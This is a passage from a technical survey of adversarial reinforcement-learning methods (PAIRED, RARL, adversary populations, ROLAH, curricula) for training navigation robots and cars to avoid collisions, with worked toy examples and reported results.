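The adversary without the collision bonus caused more collisions at first and was also better to train against. Retraining the protagonists against the adversary with the bonus raised the collision rates. Sharif and Marijan explain that this adversary hit the protagonists deliberately and that they could rarely recover, so they did not learn to avoid crashes. The adversary without the bonus, which drove off-road, kept enough distance for them to practise evading it. The ramming and the late cut-in differ in the same way.

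However, the collision-seeker may have been badly trained. Its reward was still fluctuating at the end of its 101 episodes, whereas the other adversary's had settled about halfway through. The protagonists also faced the same adversary in retraining and testing, so the low rates of 0.08 and 0.07 may not carry over to a held-out adversary. Retraining against the collision-seeker did make both protagonists drive off the road less often, and it delayed their first crash from 60 to 92 seconds for one car and from 28 to 114 seconds for the other.

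A collision bonus can also lead the adversary to repeat a single tactic. In *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020) trained a protagonist to follow a 1.4-kilometre route in CARLA while an adversary drove towards it. They rewarded the adversary for hitting the protagonist, getting close to it and driving fast, and penalized the adversary for hitting anything else. They also rewarded progress towards the protagonist's starting point and penalized sharp steering and straying far from a planned route.

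Without those three terms, the adversary learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the way. Gupta and colleagues note that this produces many collisions but less varied training data. A protagonist could train on thousands of these episodes and learn only how to deal with a circling car.

With the full reward, training against the adversary helped in ordinary traffic. Gupta and colleagues compared a baseline that had trained alone with two protagonists that started as copies of it and then trained with the adversary for 243,000 and 353,000 episodes. Each drove 100 trials per condition. All three completed the route in every trial on an empty road.

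| Test | Baseline | 243,000 episodes | 353,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered 95% of the route among 50 moving vehicles | 23% | 49% | 61% |
| Covered 95% of the route with 5 parked vehicles in the way | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| Hit by the trained adversary | 22% | 34% | 28% |

The protagonists that had trained with the adversary got further in traffic than the baseline, but the adversary also hit them more often. Gupta and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to the adversary having trained against these protagonists. The baseline had never encountered another vehicle in training, so part of the improvement in traffic may come from practice with any second car, hostile or not. This makes the improvement weaker evidence for adversarial rewards.

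### Estimating regret with a second solver

Regret avoids rewarding unavoidable crashes, but calculating it requires an estimate of the best possible return. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), which obtains this estimate by training a second solver, the *antagonist*, on the same tasks as the protagonist. The antagonist tries to succeed where the protagonist fails, not to attack it, and the adversary designs environments in which their returns differ as much as possible.

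Their main experiment used mazes on a grid with 169 free squares. The solvers see only a small patch of the maze and the direction they are facing. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze. It places the starting point, the goal and then up to 50 wall blocks, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the same maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
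4. The adversary and the antagonist adjust their networks to increase this number, and the protagonist adjusts its own to reduce it.

In one variant, the solvers learn from the ordinary maze reward instead, and only the adversary uses regret.

A solver that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that never reaches it gets 0. If the adversary walls off the goal, both solvers get 0 and so does the adversary. If the protagonist fails a maze, the adversary gets 0.82 when the antagonist solves it in a fifth of the allowed time, but only 0.55 when the antagonist takes half. The adversary therefore gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones, which creates a curriculum.

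Dennis and colleagues also prove that the protagonist would have the policy with the smallest worst-case regret if this process settled into an equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the protagonist can't improve by changing its policy alone, and the adversary and antagonist can't improve even by changing theirs together.

Their small example shows how this differs from the minimax objective. Policy A scores 0 in each of two environments. Policy B scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where success is impossible. A minimax rule selects policy A, which never succeeds, because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Policy A's worst-case regret is 100, because it misses the success available in the first environment, while policy B's is at most 1. Minimising worst-case regret therefore selects policy B, which succeeds where success is possible.

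Choosing the policy with the highest average score over random environments can also favor one that fails in some of them. In a second example, there are five environments, and a score of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy scores 75 in all five. Each of five other policies scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one, for a higher average of 80. The first policy has a worst-case regret of 25, compared with 100 for the others.

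Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with minimax training and domain randomisation on mazes that none of the protagonists had seen. The two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze, were designed by hand. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

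PAIRED had a clear lead but still failed more than 80% of the time on the harder maze. The differences were much smaller on easy layouts. These mazes had no moving obstacles, so the experiment supports using regret to choose training tasks but does not show that doing so teaches a robot to avoid traffic.

A second experiment used disturbances more like those of Ma and colleagues. The protagonist was a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and the adversary applied twisting forces to its joints. The limit on the adversary's strength rose over the first 300 rounds of training until it matched the robot's own strength. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's return to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, and its protagonist coped better with changes in mass and friction.

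### When the second solver is a poor guide

PAIRED estimates regret by replacing the best possible return with the antagonist's return, and the two can differ widely. Suppose an antagonist handles the slow crossing perfectly but, like the robot, averages −5 against the late cut-in. The estimated regret for the cut-in is then 0 instead of 15. The slow crossing still earns the adversary 1, so the adversary favours it over the cut-in, the move the robot most needs to practise.

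The proof also depends on the adversary and antagonist coordinating. If they don't, the objective only pushes the protagonist to become as good as the antagonist, as *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out. Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by using the best performer in a group, or whichever of two solvers was ahead. Both versions did worse than a fixed antagonist, though still better than minimax training and domain randomisation on the hard mazes. The researchers suspect that changing the antagonist prevented it from coordinating with the adversary.

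Too much coordination causes the opposite problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt by the PAIRED researchers to use the method for robot control, with an adversary that could change the resistance of a joint during the episode. The adversary appeared to make the task easier for the antagonist and to apply much stronger forces to the protagonist. In the room, the adversary would do the same by crossing slowly in front of the antagonist and ramming the protagonist. The antagonist would get 15 and the protagonist −15, so the estimated regret would be 30, twice what the adversary can earn from an honest cut-in, and the protagonist would learn nothing useful.

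The researchers did not establish how the adversary told the two solvers apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the solvers had begun to visit different states, which let the adversary recognise them. The published hopper experiment avoids this problem because its adversary sees only the time step, and both solvers receive the same forces. An adversary that drives a car and reacts to the protagonist lacks this safeguard. PAIRED therefore seems better suited to layouts and trajectories that the adversary fixes in advance.

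Even without collusion, the protagonist may never catch up with the antagonist. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found this in simulated racing, where the adversary draws the track. Early tracks exploited the protagonist's weaknesses so heavily that it never recovered. After about 2 million training steps the tracks became much simpler, but only the antagonist did well on them. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple circular tracks. The adversary kept earning reward from the performance gap between the two solvers, whether or not the protagonist was closing it.

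Mediratta and colleagues also saw the adversary settle on a narrow range of mazes before training was complete. They gave all three learners a bonus for varied behaviour, which encouraged the adversary to explore more designs. When the protagonist fell behind, they had it imitate the antagonist, which by construction can already do the task. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or exceeded the leading alternatives in their maze and racing tests. A designer can detect the original problem by plotting both solvers' returns alongside environment difficulty. A persistent gap on increasingly easy tasks means the curriculum has stopped working.

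### Estimating regret without an antagonist

Other methods estimate regret without an antagonist. They generate random environments, score each one by its estimated regret, and train more often on those with high scores. One common score is the agent's highest return so far in an environment minus the return its network predicts. Another is the average amount by which results exceeded the network's predictions, counting only the moments when they did better.

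In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked both scores in a simulator of wheeled robots that navigate by laser scanner. Neither score reliably identified the layouts that the robot could solve only some of the time. Both tended to rise with the success rate, so the robot spent much of its training on layouts it had already mastered. The researchers suspect that a robot with such a limited view predicts its own returns badly, which makes the scores noisy. When several robots shared the space, the leading methods did no better than training on random layouts.

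Regret itself can be a good training signal. On solvable layouts, failure rate corresponds closely to true regret. When Rutherford and colleagues trained robots only on solvable layouts and ranked the layouts by failure rate, the robots became much more robust. The same method did poorly when unsolvable layouts were included, because it ranked them first, since robots always fail on them.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed *learnability* as a practical replacement for regret. It is p × (1 − p), where p is the protagonist's current success rate. In the room, the robot always survives the slow crossing and never survives the ramming, so both score 0. The robot survives the late cut-in 40% of the time, so that move scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Learnability therefore selects the same move as regret, but can be computed without knowing the best possible return. In their robot simulator, learnability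 outperformed the existing regret estimates with both one robot and several. But it needs extra episodes to measure p, and it applies only to tasks that end in clear success or failure.

Success rates do not distinguish a task that the protagonist has never solved from an impossible one. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so that the agent must first fetch a key. An agent that has not learned to use keys fails every maze with a blocked route, so its learnability there is 0. PAIRED would have the same problem if neither solver had learned to use keys, since both would score 0 and the estimated regret would also be 0.

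Mead and colleagues instead give high scores to environments where the agent does worse than its own network predicted at some point along the way. They also have the generator build the maze as the agent explores it, so the generator is rewarded for each part and not just for the finished maze. The combination consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in large mazes. But the network's predictions can be too optimistic about an impossible maze, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable mazes until the agent has solved them once.

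## Alternating the two learners and keeping more than one adversary

The navigation agent and the adversary both learn, and each one's progress changes the problem the other is solving. Pinto and colleagues handled this in RARL by training one policy while the other stayed frozen, then swapping them. The two policies can still end up cycling through the same strategies.

### The RARL algorithm

RARL starts with two neural networks whose parameters are random. Each round of training then has five steps:

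1. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both policies act, and record the states, the actions and the rewards.
2. Take the protagonist's actions and rewards from that record, and use a standard learning algorithm to shift its parameters towards a higher return.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times, with new episodes each time.
4. Freeze the protagonist and train the adversary in the same way, using the negative of the protagonist's rewards.
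5. Start the next round with both policies as they now stand.

The learning algorithm was TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Training took 100 rounds on the easiest task and 500 on the others. The designer chooses how many updates each side gets per turn; Ma and colleagues gave each side five.

Without step 4, the protagonist would train against an opponent that never changes, which can leave it more vulnerable to new attackers. In ARC, the 2021 study by Kuutti and colleagues, a car follower retrained against one fixed adversary lasted an average of three episodes against a fresh attacker before its first crash. The original follower had lasted 245 episodes.

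### RARL's results

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated control tasks. In one, the policy had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. In the other four, it had to move a jointed body forward. The bodies were the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, and Swimmer, a chain of three links in a thick fluid. The adversary pushed at points the researchers had picked, such as the Hopper's foot. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points and compared RARL with TRPO alone. The table gives the average return of the best policy from each method, with no adversary present.

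| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy scored 7% to 8% higher on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Its average over all the policies was higher on all four, so the gain in the average on Swimmer and Hopper must have come from fewer poor training runs.

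After training, the researchers also changed the mass of the pendulum or of the body's torso, and the friction for three of the bodies. The TRPO policies did much worse when the friction differed from its training value, while the RARL policies declined less. When both mass and friction varied on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better than TRPO for most combinations. The adversary had only applied forces, so these results are evidence of robustness to conditions absent from training.

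None of the five tasks involved navigation, obstacles or other traffic. The results show that alternating between the two learners can work with neural networks, but not that it teaches a robot to avoid collisions.

### A corridor where taking turns never ends

Suppose the robot meets the cart in a corridor with just enough room to pass. Each picks the left or right side, as seen from the robot's end. The robot gets +1 if they pick different sides and −1 if they pick the same side and collide. Suppose also that each learner trains long enough on its turn to find the best reply to its frozen opponent.

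| Turn | Who learns | Cart | Robot | Robot's return at the end of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | Left | Right | +1 |
| 2 | Cart | Right | Right | −1 |
| 3 | Robot | Right | Left | +1 |
| 4 | Cart | Left | Left | −1 |

Turn 5 is the same as turn 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The robot does perfectly against the cart it has just trained on, but the next cart always beats it. A designer who checks the return only at the end of the robot's turns will therefore think the policy is flawless. The designer can detect the cycle by checking whether the return jumps up and down as the turns change, and whether the robot loses to saved copies of earlier adversaries. After turn 3, for example, it would hit the cart from turn 1.

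Smaller updates do not help. Let p be the probability that the robot goes left and q the probability that the cart does. The robot's expected return is then

J = −(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If the two sides take small gradient steps in turn, the point (p, q) circles around (½, ½) without reaching it. If they step at the same time, the circle widens until one side hits a limit.

By the formula, a robot that goes left half the time gets 0 whatever the cart does. With any other p, the cart can push the robot's return below 0, so the half-half mix is the best worst-case policy and 0 is the value of the game. The order of commitment matters in the corridor unless both sides can randomize. Without randomness, a robot that commits first gets −1 and one that replies gets +1.

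The robot could also have a third action, waiting, which is worth 0.2 whatever the cart does. Since 0.2 is more than 0, the best worst-case policy is then to wait every time, and the robot never gets through the corridor. If real carts keep left 80% of the time regardless of what the robot does, going right would earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, three times as much as waiting. Waiting is still the correct answer to the minimax objective, so this over-caution is not a failure of training.

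The robot will not learn to wait while the two learners are still cycling. Against a cart that always blocks the left, going right earns 1, so the robot has no reason to wait. Waiting earns the most only when the cart blocks each side between 40% and 60% of the time. Stopping the cycling can therefore make the robot more cautious. Once the robot always waits, the cart gets −0.2 whichever side it blocks, so it has nothing left to learn from. The designer can correct this by giving waiting a negative reward. With a reward of −0.1, the half-half mix is again the best policy.

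### Replying to the average of past opponents

*Fictitious play*, proposed by George Brown in 1951, has each side reply to its opponent's average past behaviour instead of its latest policy. Suppose the cart has blocked the left in 60 of the last 100 rounds. Going right earns the robot an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it goes right. Once the robot has gone right more often than left, the cart's best reply is to block the right, which moves the cart's record back towards an even split. Both keep switching sides, but their records approach half left and half right.

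*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) cites proofs that these averages converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A later version of the method works with approximate replies, which makes it suitable for neural networks. In neural fictitious self-play, each side has two networks. One learns the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour, and the other learns to imitate its own side's past behaviour. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simpler approach, common in more recent work, of saving past versions of the opponent and drawing one uniformly at random.

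The guarantee applies to the average policy, not the latest reply. Against a cart that goes left and right equally often, a robot that always goes left scores 0, the same as one that mixes, but the next cart trained against that robot will beat it. So the designer has to deploy the average policy or test the latest reply against new opponents. Averaging also has no effect on an adversary that is too strong. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, averaging helped only when combined with the cooperative term in the adversary's reward.

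### One training run finds one kind of attack

Averaging over past versions of a single adversary also adds little variety if they all attack in the same way. A 2020 study by Kuutti and colleagues, in which an adversary in the lead car attacked two car followers, provides evidence that they often do. The study covered four speed ranges and five training runs for each follower, for a total of 100,000 episodes, or more than 8,000 simulated hours.

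The adversaries caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation-trained follower and 16 with the one trained by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in the hand-designed tests, where the imitation-trained follower had looked safer because it stayed at least 23.8 metres behind the car in front, while the other came within 7.8 metres.

The adversary tended to settle on one way of causing collisions in each training run, but the method differed between runs. In one run, the lead car kept speeding up and slowing down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, then braked as hard as it could. In another, it slowed both cars to a low speed, pulled away to its maximum speed, waited for the follower to chase it and then braked. Both attacks exploited the imitation-trained follower's habit of accelerating to close a gap, but a follower that learned to recognise the first could still crash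 in the second.

A designer who trains one adversary once will see only part of what can go wrong, and will see more by training several from different random starting points.

### Training against several adversaries at once

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues measured how much a protagonist overfits to one adversary. They trained several protagonists, each with its own adversary, and then swapped the adversaries. Each protagonist scored well against its own adversary and far worse against the others, even though every adversary had the same limits. Protagonists trained with three adversaries each still scored well after the same swap.

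They illustrate the problem with the example of a robot walking east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to push against it and may become unstable when the wind stops. Adding randomness to the adversary does not help much, because a standard policy network outputs an average force plus noise at each step, so gusts from the two sides cancel out over an episode. Two networks can produce a strong, steady wind from the north in some episodes and from the south in others, which one such network cannot do. They serve the same purpose as the half-half mix in the corridor.

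Vinitsky and colleagues' method, RAP (robustness via adversary populations), starts with several randomly initialized adversaries and picks one at random for each episode. The protagonist learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it was picked for. RAP doesn't force the adversaries to differ, so the researchers rely on the random initialization and on the fact that a protagonist that overfits to one adversary becomes easier for the others to exploit.

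RAP was tested after training by changing the friction of individual body parts. The table shows the average return over eight such tests and ten training runs.

| Body | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries worked much better than training against one on Hopper and somewhat better on HalfCheetah, but made almost no difference on the four-legged Ant. The gain on Hopper came from five of the eight tests. In the other three, the return never rose much above 600, however many adversaries were used, and training without an adversary gave about 560.

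A single adversary helped little on HalfCheetah, and in a separate set of Hopper tests it lowered the return from 1,182 to 1,094. This conflicts with the results of Pinto and colleagues, who developed RARL. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their adversary altered the motor commands, while RARL's pushed at hand-picked points. They also say they do not know why a population of adversaries helps. It may approximate a random mix, or it may just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong.

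ARC provides the closest evidence on collisions. The table extends the earlier results to other numbers of adversaries and gives the number of collisions with fresh attackers per 2,500 episodes.

| Adversaries in training | Collisions | Episodes before the first collision |
|---|---|---|
| None (original follower) | 800 | 245 |
| 1 | 1,150 | 16 |
| 5 | 456 | 538 |
| 10 | 224 | 532 |
| 25 | 78 | 1,146 |
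| 50 | 320 | 775 |

The training curve with 25 adversaries also shows no sign of a cycle. The adversaries' reward rose over about the first 1,000 episodes, then fell and settled near 0.5 per step, its value at the intended headway.

More adversaries did not always help. Kuutti and colleagues kept the total at 2,500 training episodes, so each adversary got about 100 episodes when there were 25 adversaries and about 50 when there were 50. They think 50 episodes were too few for the follower to learn to counter each adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues also kept total training fixed, and on Hopper the benefit peaked at three adversaries. The best number therefore seems to depend on the amount of training as well as the task. A designer who adds adversaries will probably need to add episodes too.

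Training this way can take little computing. Vinitsky and colleagues report that training with several adversaries took no longer than with one, because the computer can process all the adversaries' networks together, although their machines ran out of memory at eleven adversaries. They estimate that repeating all their main experiments would cost about $180 in rented computing. ARC reduced its computing by training in a neural network that imitated the driving simulator and ran up to 20 times faster than the simulator.

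### Updating only the worst few

Drawing adversaries at random means that the protagonist spends as much time on the weak ones as on the strong ones. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, concentrate on the strong ones instead. Their method, ROLAH, kept ten adversaries and worked with the worst three at any time:

1. Run the protagonist against all ten adversaries and estimate its return against each.
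2. Update the three adversaries that held it to the lowest returns, and leave the other seven unchanged.
3. Run all ten again, since the ranking may have changed.
4. Update the protagonist on episodes with the three that are now the worst.

The protagonist maximises its average return against three adversaries, which is less pessimistic than preparing only for the worst one. Dong and colleagues think this protects against over-caution, because one unrealistic adversary can no longer determine the whole policy.

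The experiments compared ROLAH with RARL and a ten-adversary version of RAP, all using TRPO. Fresh adversaries were then trained against each finished protagonist. The table gives each protagonist's return against the most damaging of these adversaries, rescaled so that higher is better, and the spread of that return.

| Body | No adversary | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
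| HalfCheetah | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 ± 0.26 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |

ROLAH's protagonists also did at least about as well as the others with no disturbance, so the extra robustness did not reduce nominal performance. The results were more mixed with PPO instead of TRPO. ROLAH still led on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on Hopper a single adversary did just as well (0.88 against 0.87) and RAP did worse than both (0.68).

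Updating all ten adversaries instead of three lowered the worst-case return on Hopper from 0.84 to 0.63. The agent trained this way failed even against the worst adversary in its own group, which it had trained against throughout.

ROLAH needs more simulation time per round than RARL because it runs episodes with all ten adversaries twice, whereas RARL runs them with only one. If the methods trained for the same number of rounds, ROLAH had far more simulated experience, which may explain part of its lead.

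Dong and colleagues also try to prove that a modest number of adversaries is enough. One theorem concerns a fixed set that covers every possible adversary to within an error ε. They conclude that the set needs about 1/ε members, but the theorem gives only a minimum size, so the true number could be far larger. Another theorem covers adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has a 1% chance of being close enough to the worst case, it takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance that at least one is. The evidence for using ten adversaries therefore comes from the experiments.

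### When taking turns makes the system unstable

Going round in circles is at least harmless in a simulator. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that RARL's turns can also drive a system out of control. They studied the simplest case that control engineers use, in which the next state is a fixed linear combination of the current state, the protagonist's action and the adversary's disturbance. In their one-dimensional example,

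next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where x is the deviation from the target, u the protagonist's action and w the disturbance. Both policies are single numbers, K and L, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. The protagonist pays a cost of x² + u² − 2.07w² per step. As in H-infinity control, the last term charges the adversary for the force it uses.

Left alone, the deviation grows 2.7-fold at each step. A protagonist with K = −4.6 shrinks it to 0.63 of its size, so the system is stable when nothing disturbs it. But when the adversary starts to learn against this protagonist, no finite disturbance is best for the adversary. L keeps growing, so the protagonist never gets its turn to learn, and once L passes about 2.5 the deviation grows without limit.

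A better starting point is not enough by itself. With K = −6.6, the system stays stable under the worst disturbance, and the adversary settles at L = −2.56. The protagonist then trains against this frozen adversary. Because the disturbance is proportional to the deviation, the cost per step becomes u² − 12.6x², so a larger deviation lowers the protagonist's cost, and its best reply is to let the deviation grow without bound. This is an extreme form of overfitting, because the protagonist exploits a penalty on the disturbance that an adversary free to adapt would stop incurring.

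Zhang and colleagues fix this by giving the adversary longer turns. The adversary trains until it finds its best reply, the protagonist takes one small step, and the adversary retrains from scratch. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium if the initial protagonist can already withstand the worst disturbance, and they give a procedure for turning an ordinary stable controller into one that can. In simulations that began with such a protagonist, alternating single updates also worked in many cases. The proof covers only linear systems, and the adversary's long turns require a lot of simulation.

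The corridor example shows why unequal turns help. If the cart always gets to reply fully, a robot that goes left with probability p can expect −|2p − 1|, which is highest at p = ½. Small steps uphill now lead to the half-half mix instead of circling it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) builds a method for neural networks on this idea, with the protagonist as the leader, who commits first, and the adversary as the follower, who replies. The protagonist can still be too cautious under this arrangement, because a robot that can wait for a reward of 0.2 would still do so. The method therefore also has the adversary optimise a weighted combination of two extreme scenarios, and the designer can adjust the weight to control how conservative the protagonist becomes.

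Other methods restrain the adversary or search directly for a mix of policies. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that a system that is hard to stabilise is easier to attack than to control, which gives the adversary an early advantage. They add a constraint meant to keep the system stable throughout training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) adds noise to the updates so that training samples many policies rather than searching for a single best pair. On simple two-dimensional problems, this method tracked the equilibrium better than ordinary optimisation.

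Most of the more recent proofs apply to a slightly altered game. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which comes from outside robotics, adds a regularisation term to both players' objectives and shows that suitable gradient methods then converge quickly to a unique equilibrium. In the corridor, a small penalty on each player for straying from an even split would make their strategies spiral inward instead of circling endlessly. In general, though, the altered game's equilibrium may differ from the original's.

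*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduced ADV-0, has a similar proof for road traffic that idealised updates converge to a unique equilibrium. It replaces the worst case with a soft minimum, −τ log E[exp(−return/τ)], where the average runs over the adversary's possible behaviours. A very small τ gives the worst case, and a very large τ gives the plain average. For a robot that always goes right in the corridor, with both blocks equally likely beforehand, τ = 1 gives −0.43, between the worst case of −1 and the average of 0.

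For the unaltered game, *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) proves that one rule for taking turns settles on a single equilibrium, even when the game has several. Regret matching makes each side favour the actions that would have done better in the past. It suits games like the corridor, where the players choose from a short list of actions. A robot's policy network chooses from a continuous range of speeds and turning rates, and it learns from a limited sample of episodes. Neither this proof nor ADV-0's, which assumes exact updates, therefore rules out cycling when such a network is trained.

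## Raising the adversary's strength at a pace the protagonist can follow

Better turn-taking does not help a robot that loses every episode. Policy-gradient algorithms compare each episode's return with the average and make the actions that led to above-average returns more likely. Suppose the robot either brakes or swerves when the cart approaches, and again receives 15 for arriving and −15 for crashing.

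| Cart's speed | Crashes if the robot brakes | Crashes if it swerves | Gain in expected return from swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Medium | 70% | 20% | 15 |
| Fast | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The robot can learn to swerve only from the medium cart, because swerving and not swerving bring the same return against the other two. Once the robot always swerves, early and late swerves may bring different returns against a somewhat faster cart. The useful cart speed therefore rises as the robot improves.

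Training against the fast cart can also do harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash lowers the return by 13.6 at step 10 but by only 5.5 at step 100. A robot that can't prevent a crash can still raise its return by delaying it, for example by turning away from the goal. This may be one source of the excessive caution that Mei and colleagues attribute to unsolvable scenes.

Ma and colleagues controlled the adversary's strength by giving it a bonus for restraint. Other researchers have adjusted its physical abilities, the randomness of its choices, the scenes it may create or the penalty for using force.

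### Faster, wider and better-informed adversaries

Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Collision-free Navigation of Human-centered Robots via Markov Games*, trained a simulated wheeled robot against groups of three adversaries. The robot had a top speed of 1 metre per second and a laser scanner that covered the full circle out to 3.5 metres. It earned 15 for arriving, lost 15 for a collision and earned 2.5 for each metre of progress. One number, τ, set the adversaries' strength. As τ rose from 0 to 1, three settings changed:

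- The adversaries' speed limit rose from 0 to 1.5 metres per second.
- Their square bodies grew to four times their original width.
- The typical error in their knowledge of other agents' positions shrank from about 2.2 metres to 3 centimetres.

These settings don't improve at the same rate. At τ = 0.1, the position error is already down to about 10 centimetres, while the adversaries' speed limit is only 0.15 metres per second. Above τ = 2/3, they are faster than the robot, which then has to dodge them or reach the goal first.

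The robot practised against three kinds of attack in parallel simulations, each with its own reward:

- **Chasing:** an adversary earned 2.5 for each metre it closed on the robot and 15 for hitting it.
- **Blocking:** the reward was the same, minus 2.5 for each metre the robot gained towards its goal.
- **Crossing:** the chasing reward applied, but the goal lay behind the adversaries, so the robot had to get past them.

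None of these rewards discouraged unavoidable collisions, so τ was the main restraint on the adversaries.

Ye and colleagues compared three schedules for raising τ. The discrete schedule used only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and the linear one raised τ steadily. The sigmoid one followed an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(i − E/2)), where i is the current episode and E is the total number of episodes. As written, this formula would produce almost the whole rise within about ten of the roughly 2,000 episodes. The researchers presumably stretched the curve, since the robot's reward changed smoothly under this schedule.

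Under the discrete schedule, the robot's reward fell sharply at each of the two jumps and recovered within several episodes. All three schedules ended with a reward of about 20. In a test where two groups of three robots swapped places without adversaries, the discrete schedule gave the fastest and shortest trips, followed by the linear one. Ye and colleagues conclude that sharp changes make the robot more robust, but this test measured efficiency in ordinary conditions. They also did not train a robot at full strength from the start, so the experiment can't show that a gradual rise was necessary.

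They compared their robot with three earlier methods:

- ORCA calculates avoiding movements on the assumption that the other agents will also give way.
- CADRL is a learned policy that receives the exact states of the other agents.
- DRLMACA is the method of Long and colleagues, in which all the robots share one learned policy.

All the methods had high success rates when the robots swapped places. Ye and colleagues' robot did best overall against adversaries, with its clearest lead in the chasing scenes. ORCA did badly because the adversaries did not give way. CADRL did fairly well and stayed fast, but succeeded less often than without adversaries. DRLMACA took unusually long detours when other agents headed straight for it.

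The adversaries in this test came from the same training run as Ye and colleagues' robot, so it had practised against them and the other methods had not. Its lead may therefore reflect familiarity with these opponents, and is little evidence of how it would perform against held-out adversaries. Ye and colleagues also ran the policy from the discrete schedule on a physical Turtlebot3, first among people walking at random and then with several people trying to block it. They describe smooth navigation in many difficult situations but do not give the number of trials or collisions.

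*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) offers some evidence from drones about what happens without a schedule. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo started with a policy that already had some robust training, then trained it further while falsifying its observations by increasing amounts. They tested it with false satellite positioning signals, which were absent from training. Under constant false signals, the drone trained on this schedule completed 99% to 100% of its missions. The best of the robust methods without the schedule completed 20% to 24%, fewer than a policy with no robust training.

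The schedule may not account for all of the gain, because Panda and colleagues also kept the errors in the policy's predictions of its own return similar from one stage to the next. They did this to stop the policy from losing earlier skills.

### Starting with an adversary that chooses almost at random

An adversary can keep its full speed and force while choosing its moves partly at random. Game theorists call this *bounded rationality*. In one standard model, the probability of each move is proportional to

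exp(value of the move to the adversary / α)

where α is the *temperature*. A high temperature makes all moves almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero makes the adversary pick the best one nearly every time. (ADV-0 also uses a temperature, to sample its adversary's behaviour.) The table applies this rule to the cart's three moves under the zero-sum reward, which were worth −14, 5 and 15 to the adversary.

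| Temperature | Slow crossing | Late cut-in | Unavoidable ramming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| 10 | 4% | 26% | 70% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

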